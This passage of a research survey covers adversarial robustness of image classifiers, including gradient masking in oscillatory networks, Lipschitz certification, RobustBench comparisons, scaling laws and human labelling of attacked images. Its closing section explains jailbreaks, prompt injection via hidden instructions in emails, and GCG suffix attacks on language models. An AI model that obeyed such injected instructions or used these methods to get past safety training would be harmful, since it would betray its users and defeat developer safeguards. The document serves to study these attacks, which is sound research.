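Habibi and colleagues used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 random starts. This is appropriate for a random network. But this version contains only two attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the DLR loss, and leaves out the targeted attacks and Square Attack. Both of its attacks need useful gradients through the oscillators. Habibi and colleagues also made adversarial images with PGD on a ResNet-50 and transferred them:

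| Network | Clean accuracy | Randomised AutoAttack | Transfer from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory, no pre-training | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillatory, with pre-training | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |

Adversarial images made for a different network fooled the pre-trained network more often than attacks with full access to its weights did. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking. The benefit of pre-training also falls from 11.7 points under AutoAttack to 3.5 under the transfer attack, so weaker gradients may account for much of it. Even without a new attack, the network's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below the leading entry's 73.71%.

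Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. In support of their result, they note that robust accuracy under PGD falls steadily from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. These results rule out a complete loss of gradient information but not a partial one. The network with k-winners-take-all also kept more than 70% accuracy under a transfer attack, before the attack using averaged gradients reduced it to almost zero.

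The result is also very sensitive to the settings. Raising *N* from 2 to 4 increased clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are coupled too tightly for an attacker to steer them separately. Another possibility is that the gradients mislead the attack at *N* = 2 but not at *N* = 4. Two of their listed trial runs have identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, which suggests either unstable training or an error in the list.

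Several tests could help settle the question. One is to run the full AutoAttack on the version with fixed starting positions, which reached 76.81% robust accuracy, so randomness is not essential. An attacker could also average gradients over noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did, or transfer adversarial images from the *N* = 4 network, which is much more similar to the defended network than a ResNet-50 is.

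The experiments so far show that the oscillatory design resists some attacks that completely defeat an ordinary network trained on clean images, but not that it is as robust as the best adversarially trained networks.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A different kind of architecture lets designers prove robustness without running any attack. If they keep the network's Lipschitz constant small, no attack can change the class scores by much, whatever the gradients look like.

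The constraint works layer by layer. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most *L*<sub>1</sub> and the next by at most *L*<sub>2</sub>, together they stretch them by at most *L*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub>. Ten layers that each double distances could therefore stretch a change by a factor of 1,024. For a linear layer, the limit is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value makes the limit 1 for every layer, and so for the whole network. Another option is to use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly.

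The proof of robustness compares this limit with the *margin* *m*, the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. Suppose an attack changes the image by δ, measured by its Euclidean length. The whole list of scores then moves by at most *L*‖δ‖. The attacker does best by lowering the top score and raising a rival by equal amounts. If each changes by *a*, the list moves by √(*a*² + *a*²) = √2*a*, so *a* is at most *L*‖δ‖/√2. The difference between the two scores falls by 2*a*, or at most √2*L*‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

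$$\|\delta\|<r=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This *r* is the *certified radius*. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase it, because that multiplies both *m* and *L* by ten.

Suppose a network with *L* = 1 gives a CIFAR-10 image a score of 2.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", with all other classes lower. The margin is 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85. No change to the image whose Euclidean length is below this radius can alter the predicted label.

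*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose radius is at least as large as the attack limit. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

The usual limit of 8/255 per colour value is hard to certify in this way. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of length (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, and certifying a radius of 1.74 would need a margin of 2.46. The radius of 0.85 covers only about 3.9/255 per value. Larger images are harder still, because the required radius grows with the square root of the number of colour values.

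The bound can also be much too pessimistic. If one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every distance unchanged, but multiplying their limits gives a factor of 4. A single constant for the whole network must also cover every possible input, including those that look nothing like a photograph. Forcing every layer to be smooth also restricts what the network can learn. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that fitting the training data smoothly may require a very large network.

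RobustBench contains one entry with a proven robust accuracy at 8/255, a small five-layer network from 2020. It relies on a special training method instead of a Lipschitz constraint, but it shows how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a proof. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 points below the true robust accuracy. The network scores far below the leading entry because its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with 93.68%.

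Carmon and colleagues found that extra photographs can improve certified accuracy too. Generated images might bring a similar gain, but a Lipschitz constraint limits what a network can fit, so a constrained network may benefit less from imperfect images.

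## How much does each of the three families contribute?

The three families can be compared on one test because RobustBench lists enough ordinary networks, without layers that might mislead AutoAttack. The table groups entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 so that mainly one thing changes within each group. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in this ranking, none published after 2024, so the ranking omits newer results such as the vision transformers of Wu, Song and colleagues.

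| Family and what stays fixed | Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training mechanism** (WideResNet-34-10, no extra data) | Original adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | +9.04 |
| | TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% | +3.09 |
| | Decoupled KL | 85.31% | 57.09% | +0.92 |
| **Data** (WideResNet-70-16) | No extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% | – |
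| | 1 million DDPM images | 88.54% | 64.20% | +7.06 |
| | 100 million DDPM images | 88.74% | 66.10% | +1.90 |
| | 50 million EDM images | 93.25% | 70.69% | +4.59 |
| **Capacity** (100 million DDPM images) | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% | – |
| | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% | +4.88 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | +2.72 |
| **Design** (size of a WideResNet-70-16, 50 million EDM images) | Standard | 93.25% | 70.69% | – |
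| | Modified shape and components | 93.27% | 71.07% | +0.38 |

From the first to the last entry, robust accuracy rises by 13.05 points for the training mechanism, 13.55 for data, 7.60 for capacity and 0.38 for design. Only the data group also gains much clean accuracy, about eight points.

The capacity group is the cleanest comparison, because all three networks come from the same paper and used the same generated images. (A PreActResNet-18 is a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution.) The other groups have larger differences:

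- **Training mechanism.** The original network used poor settings. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with plain adversarial training on the same architecture, so about eight of the 13 points come from ordinary settings and five from newer methods. The TRADES entry also used a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255, or 0.0314. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES at both limits in seven otherwise identical pairs of runs. Robust accuracy at the smaller limit ranged from 0.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so this difference is minor.
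- **Data.** The entries come from papers published between 2020 and 2023, and the runs with more images also lasted longer. The last step uses a better generator, half as many images and label smoothing.
- **Design.** The modified network combines several changes. The figures for the standard network are identical to those of Wang, Pang and colleagues, so the comparison is probably between networks from two research groups.

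The pattern is similar in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100. Training with one million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 30.03% to 34.64%, and training with 50 million better ones raised it to 42.66%. With those 50 million images, the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 was 3.9 points higher than that of a WideResNet-28-10, while the decoupled KL loss added only 0.4 points to the smaller network.

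### Why the gains cannot be added

Adding the four totals to the original network's 44.04% gives 78.62%, almost five points more than the leading entry achieves, even though that entry has a larger network and more generated images than any entry in the table. The sum is too high partly because the groups overlap. For example, the data and capacity groups already use a better loss and better settings than the original network, so their gains are measured from a different baseline.

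The credit for a gain also depends on which change comes first. Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of WideResNet in both a standard and a modified design, with one million generated images each time. The standard WideResNet-28-10 reached 61.66% robust accuracy and the modified WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.33%, a difference of 4.67 points. There are two ways to get from one to the other:

- **Size first.** The larger network adds 3.36 points, and the new design then adds 1.31.
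- **Design first.** The new design adds 3.45 points, and the larger network then adds 1.22.

Whichever change is added first gets credit for nearly three quarters of the improvement. Comparing papers in order of publication favors early methods in the same way, because they were measured against weak baselines, while later methods had to improve on networks that already included the early ones.

For example, a late improvement to the objective, decoupled KL, raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.73% on a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images. This gain of 0.42 points is far smaller than the nine points that separate TRADES from the original network. But the 67.31% network was already trained with a TRADES loss, so the comparison measures the benefit of replacing one good loss with another. A good loss could contribute more than that to the final network.

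Gains this small could also be due to chance. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports ten training runs of the same WideResNet-28-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so neither the 0.42 points for decoupled KL nor the 0.38 for the modified design is clearly more than noise. Wang, Pang and colleagues found a smaller spread of 0.12 points with generated images, which would make both gains more convincing.

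*RobArch* (2023) criticises earlier studies of depth, width and activation functions for letting total capacity change along with the design, so that a network can look better designed only because it is larger.

### What a factorial experiment would measure

A *factorial experiment* trains a network for every combination of the changes under study, using the same code and the same tests. With two changes, A and B, there are four results: *R*<sub>0</sub> with neither change, *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* with one, and *R<sub>AB</sub>* with both. Their *interaction* is:

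$$I=R_{AB}-R_A-R_B+R_0$$

If *I* is zero, the two gains add up. If it is positive, each change makes the other more useful, and if it is negative, the gains overlap. In Peng and colleagues' example, the interaction between size and design is 66.33 − 65.02 − 65.11 + 61.66 = −2.14 points, so enlarging the network helps less once the design has been improved, and improving the design helps less once the network has been enlarged.

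The experiment would need 2⁴ = 16 combinations to cover the three families, with capacity and design as separate changes. An interaction calculated from four single runs has twice the standard deviation of one run, or about 0.5 points. But the experiment measures each interaction four times, once for every setting of the other two changes. Averaging these measurements lowers the standard deviation to 0.25 points, and training each combination twice lowers it to 0.18.

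That would take 32 networks, far fewer than the 150 or more that Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained. The difficulty is the length of each run. Their basic training lasted 200 epochs, while the best WideResNet-70-16 with generated images needed 2,000.

The choice of settings is another problem. The best TRADES penalty rises with the width of the network, and the best share of generated images depends on the generator. If every combination used the same settings, the experiment would favour the networks that those settings suit. Tuning each combination separately would be fairer but would multiply the computation needed.

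### Changing the loss and the data together

No published experiment seems to cover all 16 combinations on CIFAR-10, but several cover some of them. *RobustART* compares architectures trained the same way, and compares training techniques on the same architecture. This separates the effect of architecture from that of training, but is not designed to measure how they interact.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues did combine changes. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with three losses, each with and without 500,000 extra photographs from Tiny Images:

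| Loss | No extra data | Extra photographs | Gain from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 points |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 points |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 points |

TRADES improves on plain training by 1.1 points without the photographs and 1.0 points with them, so the gains from TRADES and from the data are almost exactly additive. MART gains as much as TRADES without the photographs but nothing with them, so whether the two gains add up depends on the loss. The gain from the photographs is not purely an effect of data, because those runs also used larger batches and processed twice as many images in total.

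The same study found that, without extra data, weight averaging improved robustness by as much as TRADES did.

### Changing the size and the data together

The entries with generated images allow a similar comparison for capacity. The table combines them with the networks from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that used only cropping and weight averaging. Much the same research group trained all nine, though the augmentation and the length of training may differ between columns:

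| Network | No extra images | 1 million DDPM | 100 million DDPM | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 56.66% | 58.50% | 7.98 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% | 8.94 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.17% | 64.20% | 66.10% | 8.93 points |

The largest network gains only about one point more from the generated images than the smallest does. Wang, Pang and colleagues suggested that limited capacity keeps a network from using all the generated images. Any such effect is small here, and it does not appear between the two WideResNets.

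The benefit of capacity depends more on the rest of the training. LAS-AT, a 2022 method that learns to choose the training attack, reached 56.26% with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with a WideResNet-70-16, without extra data. The larger network has nearly six times as many weights but scored only 1.35 points higher, about half the gain from a similar increase in weights in the first column of the table.

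*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) varies the size of the network, the number of images and their quality together.

### Changing size, design and training together

Peng and colleagues' results come closest to a factorial experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained three sizes of WideResNet in both designs, once with plain adversarial training and once with a million EDM images. The paired networks have about the same number of weights, and the attack is AutoAttack:

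| Size | Plain, standard design | Plain, modified design | Images, standard design | Images, modified design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.45% | 51.96% | 61.66% | 65.11% |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 49.35% | 51.78% | 62.83% | 65.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50.19% | 52.13% | 65.02% | 66.33% |

Averaged over the eight results for the smallest and largest networks, training with generated images adds 13.8 points, the modified design adds 2.6 and the larger size adds 1.6. The 13.8 points also include the effects of changes to the loss and the length of training.

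The gains from network size and design overlap. Going from the smallest to the largest network adds an average of 2.6 points with the standard design but only 0.7 with the modified one. With generated images, the modified WideResNet-28-10 matches the standard WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many weights.

However, the benefit of the modified design varies greatly with the training. On the WideResNet-28-10, it gained 3.5 points with plain adversarial training but only 0.3 with TRADES. Weak baselines may explain some of the larger gains. The standard WideResNet-28-10 reached 48.45% with plain training, while the ten networks of Gowal, Qin and colleagues averaged 50.80%. With one million EDM images and 400 epochs, the standard network reached 61.66%, while Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 63.35% with the same architecture, number of images and epochs. Against that result, the modified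 design's lead would be 1.8 points instead of 3.5.

The same difference between research groups could make the design look worse at the top of the leaderboard. If Peng and colleagues' training was also weaker with 50 million images, the modified WideResNet-70-16's lead of 0.38 points over the published standard network would understate the benefit of the design. Training both networks with the same code would show whether it does.

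### A larger experiment on fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more combinations, but it studies *fine-tuning*, in which a network already trained on a large dataset continues training on a small one. It tests every combination of 40 pre-trained networks, two losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 trained networks. Each combination has its own tuned settings, so no architecture gains an advantage from shared settings that happen to suit it.

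All networks were trained against attacks that changed each colour value by at most 4/255. The tests used clean images, common distortions such as blur, and AutoAttack under that limit and two others. The best network, a ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned with TRADES, averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. The best medium-sized network averaged 55% and the best small one 53%.

The experiment found several interactions between the families:

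- **Loss and size.** The advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training grew with the size of the network.
- **Loss and design.** TRADES helped convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention, but made little difference to networks that rely on attention.
- **Pre-training and procedure.** Networks that had been through adversarial pre-training did best when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer. When the whole network trained for 50 epochs, ordinary pre-training with labels did best, and the leading adversarially pre-trained network came ninth.

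The last result means that the best starting network depends on how much fine-tuning a researcher can do. A comparison that used only one procedure would not have shown this.

These results may not carry over to CIFAR-10. The datasets are small, the networks have at most 90 million weights, and the averages include accuracy on clean and distorted images. The 40 networks do not cover every combination of architecture and pre-training. For example, only five had adversarial pre-training, so the effects of architecture and pre-training cannot be fully separated.

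### Where architecture stands

On CIFAR-10, capacity has mattered much more than design among the best networks. With 100 million generated images, going from a PreActResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16 adds 7.6 points, a little over half the gain from either better training or more data. A better design at a fixed size can add up to 3.5 points to a smaller network, but it has added less than half a point to the best WideResNet-70-16.

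Design matters more on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues' modified ResNet-50 reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 34.96% for the standard version and 42.00% for a standard network with five times as many weights. Training still had a larger effect in Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, where it added 12 to 14 points.

Architecture also explains part of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard classifier, but only 7.6 points less than a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the differences are 17.9 and 8.5 points. Much of the gap therefore comes from comparing robust networks with more accurate architectures, although some of the best standard classifiers also trained on far more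 data. The CIFAR-10 estimate is less reliable because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for comparison with more than half of the networks.

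## How far can larger models and more data take robustness?

More data and larger networks account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10, and anyone with enough computing power can keep increasing both. Researchers can estimate what this would achieve with a *scaling law*, a formula they fit to many training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted scaling laws for adversarial training to more than 230 runs on CIFAR-10.

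### A formula for size, data and image quality

They used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights and trained them on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Training followed the recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, including the TRADES loss, but each network saw almost every image only once, so every further sample was new. The main formula is:

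$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

*L* is the TRADES loss on test images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training samples. The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. *E′* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Worse images therefore raise *E′* and shrink the part of the loss that more samples can remove.

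Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants to runs with the best images, then held them fixed and fitted ε and ζ to three lower-quality sets. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets they had kept out of the fit. It did poorly on the worst images, for which they needed a more complicated formula. They also left out small networks trained on large sets of good images, because these networks could not fit so much data, but including them barely changed the constants.

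Take a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65. The three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, so more than three quarters of the loss would remain with unlimited size and data. To convert loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

At a total loss of 0.73, this gives about 71% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Wang, Pang and colleagues had measured 70.69% for this architecture under AutoAttack, which usually gives an accuracy about one point lower than this PGD attack does.

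### How to divide a training budget

The computation for a training run follows a simple rule, which was never more than 1% off in their runs:

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\times N\times D$$

With 267 million weights and 100 million samples, this comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. The usual rule for language models has a factor of 6 instead of 7822, about 1,300 times smaller. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in this difference, because a step with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary step. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image.

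For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when *N* grows as FLOPs<sup>*a*</sup> and *D* as FLOPs<sup>*b*</sup>, with *a* = β/(α + β) and *b* = α/(α + β). Since α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half; Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 and 0.52. With ten times the computation, a trainer should therefore use roughly three times as many weights and three times as many samples.

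This holds only for good images. A second method, which takes the best combinations directly from the training curves, gave exponents of 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for data with good images, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst ones. Adding more bad images helps little, so most of the extra computation should go into a larger network when the images are bad.

At the best split, the size term and the data term are about equal. In the example above they are 0.064 and 0.109, so the network is too large for its data. For the same budget, the formula gives a best split of roughly 90 million weights and 290 million samples.

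### Testing the predictions

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained networks close to the recommended sizes. The first row is the earlier leader from Wang, Pang and colleagues, and robust accuracy is from AutoAttack:

| Network | Weights | Training FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
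| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WideResNet-82-8 beat the earlier leader by 0.9 points on the same budget, with less than a third of the weights. Larger networks trained on that budget did worse, as the law predicts. But some of the gain may come from slightly better training images and the network's design, rather than from the balance between size and data. The new network is much deeper for its width. Its width-depth ratio is about 15, close to the range of 7.5 to 13.5 that Peng and colleagues recommend, compared with 35 for the WideResNet-70-16.

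The WideResNet-94-16, which leads RobustBench, trained on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real CIFAR-10 image. The generated images came from a pool of 300 million. The network scored three points higher than the earlier leader but needed nearly seven times as much computation. Another network reached 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images and no real ones, although the image generators had learned from CIFAR-10.

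A network smaller than the best size for training can be better in use, because it classifies images faster. According to the formula, training a network half the best size on more images reaches the same loss with only about 10% more computation.

### A second scaling study

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic estimate. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation, number of attack steps and length of training, with and without one million DDPM images. For each level of computation they took the most robust network and fitted a curve:

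$$\text{accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

If robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies it by only 1.023, which adds about 1.4 points for a network at 60%. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the computation if the exponent is exactly 0.01. The curve explains 76% of the variation in the results.

The two studies measured the effects of different uses of extra computation. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than one million generated images, so their extra computation went into larger networks, stronger attacks and repeated passes over the same data, while Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as computation grew. The results are compatible, since Debenedetti and colleagues also found that robustness grew faster with computation when they used generated images. The studies share an author, so they are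 not fully independent.

In their runs without generated images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging. These choices mattered less, and the size of the network mattered more, when generated images were added.

Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached only 60.14%. They also trained a WideResNet-70-16 with what they believed to be the settings of Gowal and colleagues, and it reached 59.92%, though the original paper had reported 63.58%. They checked their code and settings but didn't find the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so an unknown detail of training can matter more than a great deal of scaling. They also trained each setting only once.

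*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of attacks falls by 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This seems more encouraging for larger models, but the average covers random changes, geometric masks and common image distortions, which are much easier to resist than AutoAttack's search for the worst permitted change.

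### The ceiling near 90%

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues has a floor, so robust accuracy has a ceiling. The following predictions come from putting their published constants into the formula, with the best split between size and data each time. They are for 40-step PGD:

| Training FLOPs | Best images so far (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
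| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Training on perfect images would improve robustness about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. Even with such images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024, and some 700 million times the computation used for the WideResNet-94-16. Under the formula, that computation would train a network with roughly three trillion weights on 45 trillion images. They conclude that scaling alone will not be enough, and that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures.

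The first few rows are more reliable than the last few. The straight line that converts loss into accuracy would give more than 100% for any loss below 0.34. The true relationship must therefore bend somewhere, and nobody knows whether it does so before the ceiling. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The column for perfect images extends a trend in FID beyond the best generator tested, and FID only imperfectly predicts how useful generated images are. The law also describes only WideResNets trained in one way. Another architecture, such as the vision transformers of Wu, Song and colleagues, could have different constants.

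### Can people label the attacked images?

A ceiling below 100% could come from an error in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to label correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that the WideResNet-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members classified each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

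The three people were right about 64% of the time on the attacked images, about 25% less than on the clean ones. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people label all 7,371 other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling.

An image counted as *valid* if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did with high confidence. The other 727 were *invalid*. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, for example when an attack had given one animal the features of another. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

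Earlier experiments also suggest that a small change can alter what an image shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers changed MNIST digits within a set limit so that people saw a different digit. On the images where this worked, a network trained to resist such changes had learned to ignore changes that mattered, and it agreed with people only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeated the test with 40 people. For 55 of 100 images with a limited number of changed pixels, at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of 8/255 can also alter the class a person sees,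 and argues that benchmarks should not count such cases as failures.

### Should the benchmark change?

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images from the CIFAR-10 robustness test. Doing so raises the WideResNet-94-16's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The study gives good reason to think the present test contains some unfair images, but it only weakly supports this particular change. The raters were three researchers from the team that proposed the change. The attack also targeted the network rather than the raters, so the 90.46% does not measure human robustness, and its match with the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. Some of the invalid images may not result from an attack, because the network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally returns such images unaltered.

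A more basic problem is that an attack finds only one of many permitted changes. If it turns a horse into something that looks like a dog, another permitted change may fool the network and still leave an obvious horse. Removing the image from the test would hide that failure. The list of invalid images also comes from attacks on a single network, and attacks on other networks would produce a different list. An attack that searches only among changes that keep the original label recognisable would be better, as Bartoldson and colleagues also recommend, but nobody has a reliable automatic test of whether the label is still recognisable. Until there is one, researchers could publish a score for the valid images alongside the usual one, with independent raters judging the attacks on each network.

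Invalid images cannot explain most of the robustness gap. When they are excluded, the network still fails on 1,902 images (19% of the original test set) that at least some raters could recognise.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Scaling has also recovered much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) found that standard networks with matching architectures are still more accurate than the robust ones, by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

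Only 41 of the 96 CIFAR-10 matches are exact, and the others use a related architecture as a proxy. Restricting the comparison to exact matches hardly changes the CIFAR-10 average, which becomes 7.92 points, but lowers the CIFAR-100 difference to 13.96 points.

For the largest networks, the proxies probably understate the loss of clean accuracy. The proxy for the WideResNet-70-16 is a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% clean accuracy, below the 96.0% listed for the much smaller WideResNet-28-10. Many of the accuracies for standard training also come from the papers that introduced the architectures, and newer training methods might raise them.

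Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables and text. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. Another gives the highest robust accuracy as 64%, but the text lists an entry with 75.28%. The tables agree with RobustBench, so they are the better source.

### Exponential misalignment

If neither unfair images nor a lack of scale fully explains the gap, the cause may be that networks assign far too many different images to each class, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and change it step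 by step to raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%.

They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures is the *participation ratio*:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λ<sub>*j*</sub> are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, *d* is 2. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, *d* is 3,072.

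| Set of images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. A set that fills almost the whole space of images also passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises to 3,072. The distance falls as the argument predicts, but 50 is still far more than the squared length of a change at the 8/255 limit, which is at most 3.

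Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the sets for the more robust networks had fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained the networks for this. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but for a few classes with the fewest dimensions, the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The trend was similar on ImageNet, where the set for a standard ResNet-50 occupied over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

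The sampling method may create part of this correlation. Each search starts from noise, which varies in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to where it began, so the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. The measured dimension would then partly reflect how easily the network is fooled instead of explaining it. The 90% threshold adds to the problem. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%, so the same threshold selects a much narrower set of images for a robust network.

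A stronger test would be to train networks to have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions and see whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues suggested that training could reduce the dimension, but did not try it. If it worked, this would improve robustness without the enormous networks and datasets that the scaling laws imply are needed.

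## Do the three families carry over to language models?

Almost all the results so far concern networks that label images. A *large language model* reads text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and writes an answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around this training. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing for somebody else, such as an email.

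### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly, but can only replace, add or remove whole tokens, so there is no gradual path from one prompt to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes to a prompt. The standard automated attack, *GCG* (greedy coordinate gradient), uses gradients to pick promising replacements for tokens in the suffix, then tests them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries.

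The attacker's limit is also harder to define for text. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 leaves most images looking the same, but text has no similar measure that works. Counting changed tokens fails because translating a request changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, while adding the single word "not" reverses it. Researchers therefore usually specify a type of attack, such as adding a suffix or rephrasing the request, instead of a distance.

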